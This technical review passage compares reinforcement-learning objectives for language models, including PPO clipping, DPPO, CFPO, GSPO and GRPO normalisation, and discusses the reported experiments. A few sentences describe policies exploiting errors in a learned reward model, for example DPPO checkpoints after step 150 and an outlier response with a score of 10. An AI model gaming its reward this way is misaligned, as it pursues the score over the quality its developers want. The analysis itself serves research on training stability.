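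For a response of 1,000 tokens, with a maximum reward of 1 and a maximum total variation *D* of 0.01, the error term is 2 × 1,000 × 999 × 0.01², or about 200. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no update can lower the average reward by more than 1, so the guarantee is uninformative. To reduce the error term to 0.1, *D* would have to be about 0.0002.

The same paper proves a second bound, which replaces the worst position with an average. Its error term is 4ξ times the total variation summed over the response and averaged over responses from the behaviour policy. The proof uses the fact that total variation can't exceed 1, so the factor for the remaining text is at most 2. With a total variation of 0.01 at each of 1,000 positions, the error term is 40, which is still useless. The bound is much tighter when the change is concentrated. If one position changes by 0.1 and the others don't change,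 the error term is 0.4, compared with nearly 20,000 for the worst-position bound.

Both bounds describe worst cases, and ordinary training often improves a policy without satisfying either. They are more useful for identifying the quantity to control, which is how far the whole distribution has moved, summed over the response.

### Where the ratio misjudges distance

A sampled token's probability ratio is a poor measure of how far the whole policy has moved, mainly because it depends heavily on how likely the token was under the old policy.

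| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Mass moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| Common | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

With the usual interval of 0.8 to 1.2, PPO stops pushing the rare token's probability up long before its ratio reaches 100. It keeps pushing the common token's probability down, even though that change moves 19 times as much probability as the rare token's would.

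The paper tested the clip's effect by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with a verifiable reward and removing the clip only for tokens whose probability under the old policy was below 0.1. The training reward rose substantially faster. Removing only the upper bound for those tokens kept entropy high but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower bound made early progress much faster, but entropy then collapsed. Removing both worked best, which agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that the two bounds have opposite effects on entropy.

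The paper also lists the tokens that GRPO clipped most often in a 4-billion-parameter model. They include numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", and the paper concludes that clipping interferes with tokens critical to reasoning. But the lists also include "the", "a" and commas, and they use raw counts, so common tokens would appear near the top anyway. The experiment with the relaxed clip is much better evidence for this conclusion.

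### Ratios that are wrong from the start

A ratio can differ from 1 before the policy has changed. Most systems generate responses with fast sampling software and compute gradients with separate training software. The two programs round numbers and carry out operations differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the model's parameters are identical. This is called the sampling-training mismatch.

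A tiny absolute error in a rare token's probability is a large relative error. If one program gives a probability of 0.00010 and the other gives 0.00015, the ratio is 1.5, although the difference is only 0.00005. *Rethinking the Trust Region* reports this pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, where ratios were volatile for rare tokens but total variation was much steadier.

A common remedy is to recompute the old probabilities with the training software, so that every ratio starts at exactly 1. But the responses still came from the sampling software's distribution. The recomputed ratio doesn't correct for the difference between the two programs' probabilities, which can grow during training.

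### Testing the distribution instead of the ratio

The paper proposes divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which keeps most of PPO's design but replaces the ratio test. DPPO drops a token's gradient only if the token's probability has already moved in the direction its advantage favours and the estimated distance between the old and new distributions exceeds a threshold. Like PPO, it always keeps gradients that would bring the ratio back towards 1.

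Because the exact distance takes too much memory to calculate, DPPO uses one of two estimates:

- The binary estimate treats the distribution as having two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. Its total variation is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability: 0.0099 for the rare token above and 0.19 for the common one.
- The top-K estimate tracks the *K* tokens that were most likely under the behaviour policy, plus the sampled token, and pools the rest into a single category. The experiments used a *K* of 20.

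Neither estimate can exceed the true distance, so staying under the threshold doesn't prove that the policy is close. In the earlier three-token example, where A stayed at 0.50 while 0.25 of probability moved between B and C, sampling A would give a binary estimate of zero. The top-K estimate would detect that change. In one run with a preference reward, the 20 most likely tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, so pooling the rest lost very little. Yet the two estimates performed similarly in a comparison on mathematics, which suggests that the changes the binary estimate misses were not a serious problem there.

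The thresholds for total variation were 0.15 or 0.20, hundreds of times larger than the value that would make the worst-position bound informative. DPPO measures something closer to what the theory requires, but it doesn't provide the theory's guarantee. It also doesn't limit the size of the gradient weight, so the rare token in the table, with a ratio of 100, would enter the update at 100 times its advantage.

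To test stability, DPPO's developers used a verifiable reward to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve. A stable algorithm should therefore approach 100% training accuracy. In each round, they collected eight responses to each of 64 problems and took four gradient steps. They chose a low-precision number format to expose numerical problems.

| Method | Limit on the update | Outcome |
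|---|---|---|
| Plain importance weighting | None | Collapse |
| CISPO | Weight capped at 3 | Earlier collapse |
| MiniRL | Ratio clip, measured from recomputed probabilities | Collapse |
| DPPO | Divergence mask, measured from sampling probabilities | Near-perfect reward |
| DPPO, altered | Divergence mask, measured from recomputed probabilities | Collapse |

The last two rows differ only in the starting point for measuring distance, so they are good evidence against using recomputed probabilities. Skipping the recomputation also reduces training compute by about a quarter.

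The developers then looked for the smallest limit that would keep training stable. Starting from plain importance weighting, they found it was enough to block updates on tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. Training collapsed again when they either raised this threshold to 0.8 or measured the fall relative to recomputed probabilities. The harmful updates made up at most 0.5% of the total.

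The experiment supports limiting negative learning on likely tokens, but it doesn't show that a divergence test is better than a ratio test. A token that has lost 0.5 of probability must have a ratio of 0.5 or less, so PPO's usual lower bound of 0.8 would also block it, provided the ratio used the sampling probabilities.

The larger runs are more relevant to that question, because every method in them measured from the sampling probabilities. They covered five setups, mostly with a 30-billion-parameter model and always with verifiable mathematics rewards. In all five, DPPO learned faster and finished higher than GRPO with a wider upper bound. CISPO collapsed in one setup and GRPO in another. All the methods capped the gradient weight at 5 by default, even though a cap of 3 had made training collapse sooner in the small tests.

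The developers also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on preference rewards from a learned reward model. After 150 steps, the average reward was 51.3 with DPPO and 36.7 with GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 59.4% before training to 77.1% with GRPO and 80.9% with DPPO.

DPPO's reward had reached 70.3 by step 450, but its later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval. The developers attribute this to the policy exploiting the reward model, so they report results from step 150. The benchmark therefore helped determine which checkpoint they reported. Limiting step size does not correct a faulty reward, and may even lead the policy to exploit the reward model's errors sooner by making optimisation more efficient.

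### A penalty instead of a cut-off

DPPO and PPO both switch a token's gradient off abruptly. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace the switch with a smooth penalty. For each token, clipping-free policy optimization (CFPO) maximises

*rA* − (|*A*|/2ε)(*r* − 1)²,

where *r* is the ratio and *A* the advantage. For a positive advantage, this objective peaks when the ratio is 1 + ε. For a negative advantage, it peaks at 1 − ε. The table shows the weight on the gradient of the token's log-probability when the advantage is +1 and ε is 0.2.

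| Ratio | PPO weight | CFPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −2.25 |

Under CFPO, the gradient that raises the token's ratio starts shrinking as soon as the ratio moves from 1, and it reaches zero at 1.2. Above 1.2, the gradient changes sign and lowers the ratio, whereas PPO's gradient is zero.

CFPO's pull toward a ratio of 1 has no upper limit. A badly scored token at a ratio of 5 has a weight of −5 under PPO and −105 under CFPO. If the rare token whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 had an advantage of +1, its weight under CFPO would be about −49,000. CFPO still relies on the sampled ratio, which exaggerates changes in rare tokens, and it squares that exaggeration. Çağatan and colleagues found that few ratios left the interval in their runs, which may be why this caused no visible trouble. A large mismatch between sampling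 and training would be a harder test.

Their tests on preference alignment are unusually useful because they changed only the objective. They trained a supervised Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters against a learned reward model, sampling two responses per prompt. The baseline used PPO's clip with RLOO advantages, which subtract the other response's reward from each response's own. The columns below give AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates with and without length adjustment, accuracy on IFEval (a test of following precise instructions) and average accuracy on six general benchmarks.

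| Method | Length-adjusted | Raw | IFEval | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.22 | 3.52 | 59.59 | 60.3 |
| Clipped | 7.25 | 18.17 | 47.00 | 53.1 |
| Clipped, no reference penalty | 8.15 | 16.39 | 44.12 | 50.5 |
| CFPO | 11.26 | 17.08 | 55.64 | 57.7 |
| CFPO, no reference penalty | 11.55 | 16.08 | 54.20 | 57.2 |

The clipped version's responses kept getting longer, which raised its raw win rate but not its length-adjusted one. With CFPO, response length stayed steady and the model lost less of its earlier ability. CFPO also depended less on the reference penalty. Removing the penalty lowered the general average by 2.6 points for the clipped version and by 0.5 for CFPO.

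Some of this difference may reflect slower learning. CFPO's reward rose more gradually, and both methods were trained with the same settings rather than stopped at the same reward. Those settings were defaults, untuned for either objective on this task. Even so, a drop of about 12 points on IFEval compared with 4 is a large difference for a one-line code change.

### Checks on entropy and on whole responses

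*Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) keeps PPO's clip and adds a second test. The test divides the new distribution's entropy at each position by the old one's. If the ratio falls outside 0.95 to 1.05, the token contributes no gradient.

The paper's example has four possible tokens with old probabilities of 0.85, 0, 0.15 and 0. After several updates, the probabilities are 0.82, 0.064, 0.07 and 0.046. If the sampled token was the most likely one, its ratio is 0.96, which PPO does not clip. But entropy has risen from 0.42 to 0.67, far outside the permitted range.

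Entropy is an incomplete measure too, because it stays the same when two tokens swap probabilities, even though the distribution changes. The new test also doesn't account for the direction of the update, so it can discard a gradient that would have undone the change. When Su and colleagues added the test to DAPO in mathematics training with a verifiable reward, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 30.3% to 31.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 45.9% to 48.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model's AIME 2024 score hardly changed, at 62.0% and 62.1%. In the runs Su and colleagues plot, entropy and gradient size were steadier with the test.

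Trust region masking applies a stricter rule, discarding a whole response if the distribution has moved too far at any position. This rule fits the worst-position bound, which separate token tests cannot enforce because one bad position changes the text that follows. But if one position in a thousand fails the test, independently of the others, the rule discards about 63% of 1,000-token responses.

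CPGD (clipped policy gradient optimization with policy drift) multiplies the advantage by the logarithm of the ratio instead of the ratio itself, clips that logarithm, and adds a KL penalty towards the behaviour policy. Unless the clip is active, only the advantage weights a token's gradient, so a ratio of 40 doesn't make the gradient 40 times larger. The KL penalty limits the size of each step, whereas the usual penalty towards the reference model limits drift from that model.

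### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, question whether to use token ratios at all. They argue that because the reward is given to the whole response, the correction for using samples from an older policy should also apply to the whole response. Importance weighting also relies on averaging over many samples, but training samples only one token from each next-token distribution. The resulting noise builds up over long responses.

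Instead of limiting each token's ratio, a method can limit the ratio of whole-response probabilities, which is the product of the token ratios. However, small changes to many tokens can multiply into an unmanageably large number. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) therefore takes the *T*th root of the product, where *T* is the number of tokens in the response. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 1.01 in this example.

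Increases and decreases in individual token probabilities largely cancel in this average, so it stays very close to 1. GSPO's clip interval is therefore 0.9997 to 1.0004, hundreds of times narrower than PPO's. In a 1,000-token response, those limits correspond to whole-response ratios of about 0.74 and 1.49. A response reaches the upper limit if just one token becomes one and a half times as likely and the others don't change.

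The same limits allow the whole-response ratio to vary more as responses get longer. In a 10,000-token response, it can range from about 0.05 to 55. GSPO's ratio also doesn't reflect token changes that cancel out. It stays at exactly 1 if one token doubles in probability, another halves, and the rest don't change. GSPO does bound the weights well in practice, because every token in an unclipped response receives the same weight, which is nearly always close to the advantage.

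Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using a verifier to score responses. They split each batch of responses into four parts and took one gradient step on each. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO because it clips whole responses, yet it reached higher training accuracy and better benchmark scores with the same computation. Changing the clip intervals didn't remove the difference in the fraction of tokens clipped.

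"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" concludes that GRPO's token gradients are too noisy to use samples efficiently. Another possibility is that GSPO's very narrow interval removes much of the data that has become stale by the later steps. The paper's comparison changes both the weights and the clip, so it can't separate these explanations. It does show that a high clip fraction doesn't necessarily mean training is wasted.

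Geometric-mean policy optimization (GMPO) uses the same averaging but clips individual tokens. Suppose a badly scored 1,000-token response contains one token with a ratio of 40, while the others stay at 1. GRPO gives the outlier 40 times the weight of its neighbours, whereas GMPO gives every token the same weight, about 1.004 times the advantage. Because outliers have so little effect, Zhao, Liu and colleagues could widen the token clipping range to between 0.67 and 1.49 in *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2026).

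They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a verifiable reward and compared several versions on five benchmarks.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.2 |
| Geometric mean, no clip | 52.3 |
| Geometric mean, response clip | 52.6 |
| Geometric mean, token clip (GMPO) | 52.7 |

These scores don't support Zhao and colleagues' claim that token clipping is more effective than response clipping. One of the five benchmarks has only 30 problems, with one attempt at each, so one more correct answer would raise the average by about 0.7 points. Their evidence on stability is better, since token ratios spread over a wider range with response clipping than with token clipping, and wider still with no clipping. Most of the accuracy gain appeared with the geometric mean alone. The full method's lead over GRPO was larger, at 63.4% to 59.3%, with a 7-billion-parameter model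 already trained to reason.

### When the experts change

GSPO's developers were particularly concerned with mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A small change in the router's scores can replace one expert with another, making the token's probability jump instead of changing gradually.

Zheng and colleagues found that after a single gradient update to a 48-layer model, about 10% of the experts (sub-networks) selected for the same response were different. This is a real change in the policy, unlike a rounding error. But the ratio now combines the effect of learning with the effect of switching experts, so it is a poor measure of how far learning has moved the token's probability.

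Their earlier remedy was routing replay, in which the training code stores which experts the old policy used and makes the current policy use the same ones when computing the ratio. GRPO needed this to converge normally on their model, but it required extra memory and communication. GSPO didn't need it, because a jump in one token's ratio has little effect on an average over many tokens. They add that they often couldn't recover a collapsed GRPO run, even after returning to an earlier checkpoint and adjusting the clip interval.

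Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, recorded such a collapse in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained it on about 40,000 mathematics problems with a verifiable reward and two gradient steps per batch. Under GRPO, the validation score fell sharply between about steps 200 and 500, then partly recovered. The model ended with an average of 71.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 74.2% before training. Training with GSPO and GMPO stayed stable, and both resulting models averaged 76.4%.

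Zhang and colleagues' method, router-shift policy optimization (RSPO), reached 77.1%. It measures how much the router's scores for the previously selected experts have changed, averaged over layers, and shrinks the token's ratio accordingly. If the logarithms of those scores have moved by 0.1 on average, the token's ratio is multiplied by about 0.90. A floor stops the multiplier from falling too far. Floors of 0.5 and 0.8 worked about equally well, while 0.2 left too many tokens with almost no influence on training. The code must also treat the multiplier as a constant. When they let gradients flow through it in a small model, training collapsed after about 40 steps.

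Switching from GRPO to either geometric-mean method brought 4.9 of the 5.6 points, so most of the improvement came from averaging over the response. The remaining 0.7 points, from tracking the router, may be noise.

The evidence on replay is less consistent. Zhang and colleagues report that replaying the old policy's routing restricted exploration and hurt performance. The DPPO experiments tested a different kind of replay, which makes the training software use the experts chosen by the sampling software. This improved DPPO's results further, although DPPO without replay already beat the other methods with it. Compressing the sampling model to save memory is a third source of changed routing, and Verma describes a case in which it switched experts during sampling. When ratios spike in a mixture-of-experts run, Verma advises checking the largest ratio, the router's entropy and the load on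 each expert.

### Limits on how stale samples may become

The simplest way to keep the policy near its samples is to replace the samples sooner. Çağatan and colleagues tested how many times a batch can be reused by training three Qwen2.5 base models on mathematics, again with a verifiable reward, using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 passes over each batch. The table shows the number of passes at which training first broke down.

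| Model size | GRPO | CFPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8 | 16 |
| 3 billion | 8 | Stable up to 16 |
| 7 billion | 16 | 16 |

CFPO extended the usable range for the two smaller models but not for the largest. Where both methods were stable, they reached similar accuracy on MATH500. CFPO scored lower on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. Many developers use four passes or fewer, where CFPO's smoother penalty offers little extra protection against collapse.

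How the extra steps arise also matters. Çağatan and colleagues found that dividing each new batch into as many as eight parts, with one step on each, didn't alone cause collapse, but reusing the same responses for eight passes did. Combining the two could also cause collapse at four passes, a level at which GRPO otherwise remained stable, if the batch was divided more finely. A developer who limits passes should therefore also count the total number of gradient steps between sampling rounds.

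When a system samples and trains in parallel, a response can be several model versions old before the first gradient step on it. Some systems discard responses over a maximum age, but age is only a rough measure of how far the policy has moved, since ten small updates may move it less than one large one. Others discard tokens or whole responses whose ratios fall outside a set range, but this has the ratio's weaknesses with rare tokens. The experiments on repeated passes are a poor guide to the right maximum age, because they combine the effects of stale responses and of training on the same responses repeatedly.

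## What does GRPO's normalisation bound, and what can it amplify?

GRPO removes PPO's value network, which is usually about as large as the policy and so adds a lot of memory and computation. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of *G* responses from the behaviour policy and uses their average score as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives another reason for the change: a reward model usually scores only the finished response, which makes it hard to train a value network that is accurate at every token.

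The advantage of response *i*, with score *r*ᵢ, is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / std,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores. Every token in the response gets this same advantage, which then goes into PPO's clipped objective. GRPO also adds a KL penalty towards a reference policy to the loss.

In the original experiments, the policy generated 64 responses to each mathematics question, and a reward model trained on correctness labels scored them. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The policy took only one gradient step per sampling round, so the clip never took effect, and the scale of the advantages, the KL penalty and the learning rate limited the update instead.

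### The scale of the signal and the reuse of samples

Adding 5 to every score in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, and so does multiplying every score by 10. The squared advantages always average 1, and no single advantage can exceed √(*G* − 1). A response reaches that maximum when it scores differently from all the others and the others are equal. The maximum is 2.65 for a group of 8 and 7.94 for a group of 64. (Some software divides by *G* − 1 instead of *G* when computing the standard deviation, which makes every advantage slightly smaller.)

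The clip does not limit this scale, so a token with a ratio of 1 and an advantage of 100 would enter the update with a weight of 100. Normalisation does not protect against stale samples either. The training code computes the advantages once per batch and applies them to the same tokens at every later step until the clip removes those tokens from the update. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse updates that subtract the group mean without dividing. They conclude that the clip matters much more than the importance weights when samples are old, and that the clip interval can often be far wider than usual.

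The maximum of √(*G* − 1) also depends on giving each response a single score. *DeepSeekMath* tested a version that scores each reasoning step, normalises those scores across the group, and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for the steps still to come. A token with twenty steps ahead of it, each with a normalised score of +0.5, gets an advantage of 10, which is more than any response in a group of 64 could get from a single score.

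### Pass-or-fail rewards

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an incorrect one scores 0, and a share *p* of the group is correct. The mean is *p* and the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, derive the two possible advantages:

correct: (1 − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)) = √((1 − *p*)/*p*)

incorrect: (0 − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)) = −√(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The table shows the results for a group of eight responses. The last two columns give the sum of their absolute advantages, with and without the division.

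| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect | Sum, divided | Sum, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 | 1.75 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 | 3.00 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 | 1.75 |

In a group of eight responses, a lone success or a lone failure gets seven times the weight of each other response. The *Gp* correct responses contribute *G*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) to the sum of absolute advantages, and the incorrect ones contribute the same amount, so the sum is 2*G*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). *Harder Is Better* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum to approximate the total update from one prompt. The sum is largest when half the responses are correct, so prompts of medium difficulty have the most influence.

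*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) makes a seemingly opposite criticism, that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. Both descriptions are right because they use different comparisons. Going from one correct answer to four multiplies the undivided sum by 2.3 but the divided sum by only 1.5, so the division narrows the gap between medium and extreme prompts without closing it.

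Hard prompts lose much more of their influence because their groups often contain no correct answer. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a success, and every answer in the remaining groups gets an advantage of zero. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which used groups of eight, found that hard prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. When hard prompts did contribute, the division multiplied their signal by 2.84 on average, slightly more than the 2.43 for easy prompts.

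Discarding the groups without a success also distorts the baseline. In the 1% example, every remaining group has a success rate of at least 12.5%, so the lone correct answer looks much less unusual than it is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

Dai and colleagues divide by the mean absolute deviation instead, which makes the sum of the absolute advantages exactly *G* for every group with unequal scores. This loosens the limit on single responses, because the largest possible advantage becomes *G*/2. A lone success in a group of 64 gets an advantage of 32 instead of 7.94. Their full method averaged 39.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.6% for GRPO, but it also gives extra weight to hard questions, so the gain can't be attributed to the new divisor alone.

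### Scores that are almost equal

GRPO's normalisation can amplify arbitrarily small differences between a reward model's scores. If two responses score 0.501 and 0.499, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.001, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same advantages. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.002 means that a judge would prefer the first response 50.05% of the time. GRPO still makes a full update, in a direction that small errors in the reward model could easily have reversed.

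Pass-or-fail rewards largely avoid this problem. In a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, the standard deviation is at least 0.33, so dividing by it multiplies reward differences by at most about 3, compared with 1,000 in the near-tie above.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. No advantage can exceed √(*G* − 1), so the instability comes more from the direction of the advantages than from their size. Random errors in the scores partly cancel over many prompts, but systematic errors don't. For example, if a reward model slightly favours longer answers, that preference becomes the whole training signal on every prompt where the responses are otherwise equally good.

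Near-ties also become more common as training makes the model's responses more alike. With a checker, the signal fades once the model answers nearly every problem correctly, because most groups then have equal scores. A reward model almost never gives exactly equal scores, so the squared advantages still average 1 even when no real differences between the responses remain. If the advantages were not divided by the standard deviation, they would shrink as the scores converged.

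For groups of two, the division also changes what the policy is trained to maximise. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that it keeps only the sign of the score difference, so a response gains from winning often, whatever the margin. Suppose a cautious style always scores 0.6, while a bold style scores 0.5 in 60% of cases and 1.0 in the rest. The bold style has the higher average, 0.7, but loses to the cautious style 60% of the time. The division therefore makes training favour the cautious style, when it would otherwise favour the bold one.

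When all the scores in a group are exactly equal, the formula gives zero divided by zero. The usual solution is to add a small constant to the standard deviation, as *AgentMath* (2025) does, which makes the advantages zero. A constant of 0.000001 has almost no effect on the near-tie above, whose advantages would still be 0.999 and −0.999. A constant of 0.01 would reduce them to about 0.09 and −0.09, while scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would still have advantages of about 0.98 and −0.98. A larger constant can therefore suppress noise, but it makes the result depend on the units of the scores again, so developers would have to choose it to suit the reward model.

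DAPO discards tied groups, keeping only those with at least one correct and one incorrect answer (*Reasoning Curriculum*, 2025). Tied groups have no gradient, but leaving them in the average shrinks the update by an amount that varies from batch to batch. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) describe the methods as different uses of the group's standard deviation: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves it out, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero. This is slightly oversimplified, because DAPO also divides by it. Filtering out exact ties is of little use with a reward model, since near-ties pass through the filter.

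**Outliers.** Suppose seven responses score 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7. The best has an advantage of +1.5 and the worst −1.5. If an eighth response scores 10, perhaps because it exploits an error in the reward model, its advantage is 2.64. The advantage of the response at 0.7 drops from +1.5 to −0.28, and that of the response at 0.1 moves to −0.47. Normalisation limits the outlier's own advantage, but training now pushes the policy away from even the best ordinary response, about 60% as strongly as from the worst.

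### Leaving out the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.501 and 0.499 then give advantages of ±0.001. RLOO, the leave-one-out method in the CFPO experiments, gives the same advantages multiplied by a constant, *G*/(*G* − 1).

Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length. GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, so a token in an incorrect answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the downward push it would get in an incorrect answer of 100. That favours long incorrect answers over short ones. In training with a verifiable mathematics reward, GRPO's responses kept getting longer after the reward had stopped improving much. Dr. GRPO's responses did not, and its incorrect answers were considerably shorter. This difference probably comes from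 the division by length, but the experiment removed both divisions together, so it provides little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

Other experiments, all with verifiable rewards, give a more direct comparison. The first row of the table comes from Dai and colleagues, who tested Dr. GRPO, and the next two come from Wang and colleagues, who tested RLOO. The last two come from *GDPO* (2026), in which Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model to call software tools and averaged five runs.

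| Task and model size | Divided | Undivided |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 37.6 | 37.4 |
| Mathematics, reasoning model, 1.5 billion | 47.1 | 46.2 |
| Mathematics, reasoning model, 7 billion | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion: accuracy | 30.2 | 29.3 |
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion: correct format | 76.3 | 0 |

The differences in accuracy are too small to be conclusive. The format result is a complete failure, probably because of how that experiment combined its rewards. Correctness earned between −3 and 3 points and correct formatting earned 0 or 1, so the spread was small on prompts where the responses differed only in format. GRPO scaled that spread up to full size, but without the division those prompts had little weight next to prompts where correctness varied. The division can therefore make a small but real difference count in the update, but it amplifies noise in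 the same way.

Two further experiments favour leaving the division out. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that the division generally lowered final performance on Countdown, a number puzzle with a verifiable reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), removing it raised scores by an average of 0.06 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learning to express uncertainty accurately.

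None of these experiments trained a model on human preferences, where near-ties should do the most harm, so the case for using Dr. GRPO with a reward model rests mainly on the arithmetic. A drawback of using it this way is that its advantages depend on the scale of the reward model's scores. If a new reward model spreads its scores twice as widely, every advantage doubles, and the same KL coefficient gives a penalty half as strong relative to the reward.

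### One standard deviation for the whole batch

Batch-wide scaling removes the dependence on the reward's units without amplifying every near-tie. REINFORCE++ uses it, and the code for its baseline variant subtracts each group's mean, then divides all advantages in the batch by a single standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* notes that batch-wide scaling is also standard in other reinforcement learning.

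In an example batch of two prompts with two responses each, one pair scores 0.501 and 0.499, and the other scores 0.9 and 0.1. Each response is 0.001 from its group mean in the first pair and 0.4 in the second. Dividing these distances by the standard deviation over all four responses, 0.283, gives advantages of ±0.004 for the first pair and ±1.41 for the second. GRPO would give ±1 for both pairs, because it divides by each group's own standard deviation.

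Within a batch, these advantages are Dr. GRPO's divided by a shared number, so the prompts have the same relative weights as in Dr. GRPO. The results on undivided advantages, including the failure to learn the format, are therefore partly relevant here. A single response can also get a much larger advantage than GRPO allows. In a batch of 1,024 responses, one extreme score can produce an advantage of up to 32 and shrink the advantages for every other prompt. If a batch mixes tasks with very different score spreads, those with the widest spread will dominate the update.

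Liu and colleagues scale within each group and then across the whole batch. When they removed the second stage, training occasionally failed to converge. This is some evidence for fixing the overall scale of a batch, but they didn't test batch-wide scaling as a replacement for GRPO's division.

### Several rewards added together

Developers often want a response to satisfy several requirements, such as being correct, short and properly formatted. Liu and colleagues point out that simply adding the rewards and normalising the total loses information. With two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although in the second case one response beat the other on both requirements rather than just one.

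Group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), an alternative to GRPO, normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then scales them across the batch. Before batch scaling, a response that wins on both requirements gets twice the advantage of one that wins on one and ties on the other.

Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO recovers a signal when the totals are equal, as when three responses earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. If the rewards have equal weight, this example gives no signal, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and add up to zero. The same is true whenever there are only two equally weighted rewards and the totals are equal.

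With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO achieved 32.8% tool-calling accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's advantage was 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in formatting. In a mathematics experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was rewarded separately for answering correctly and for staying under 4,000 tokens. Under GRPO, correctness began to fall after about 400 steps and the longest responses grew sharply, while under GDPO correctness kept improving. On AIME problems, the model finally scored 23.1% with GRPO and 29.4% with GDPO. Before this training, it scored 29.8%, but over 90% of its responses exceeded the length limit, compared with 10.8% after GRPO and 6.5% after GDPO.

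The design of the rewards mattered about as much as their normalisation. Liu and colleagues reduced the weight of the length reward for a 7-billion-parameter model, but this had little effect until the weight fell to a quarter of its original value. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, although more responses exceeded the length limit.

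All of these rewards came from automatic checks, although Liu and colleagues present the method as a way to satisfy varied human preferences. With learned reward models, normalising each reward separately could amplify noise. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.499 for tone, while another scores 0.1 and 0.501. The totals differ by almost 0.8, so GRPO favours the first response. GDPO gives the first response +1 for helpfulness and −1 for tone, and the second response the reverse. Both sum to zero, so a meaningless difference in tone cancels a large difference in helpfulness.

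### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

A score can also come from comparing the responses in a group with one another. For example, a judge might compare them in pairs and score each response by the share of comparisons it wins, or a response might receive a diversity bonus for differing from the others.

Subtracting the group mean is normally harmless because each response is scored independently, but not when scores depend on the whole group. Gao and colleagues prove that, in this case, the average GRPO update without division by the standard deviation follows a response's effect on its own reward minus 1/(*G* − 1) times its effect on the other responses' rewards. The update therefore reinforces a response partly for lowering the others' scores, as in a zero-sum tournament. An update that maximised the group's total reward would instead add the effect on the others in full.

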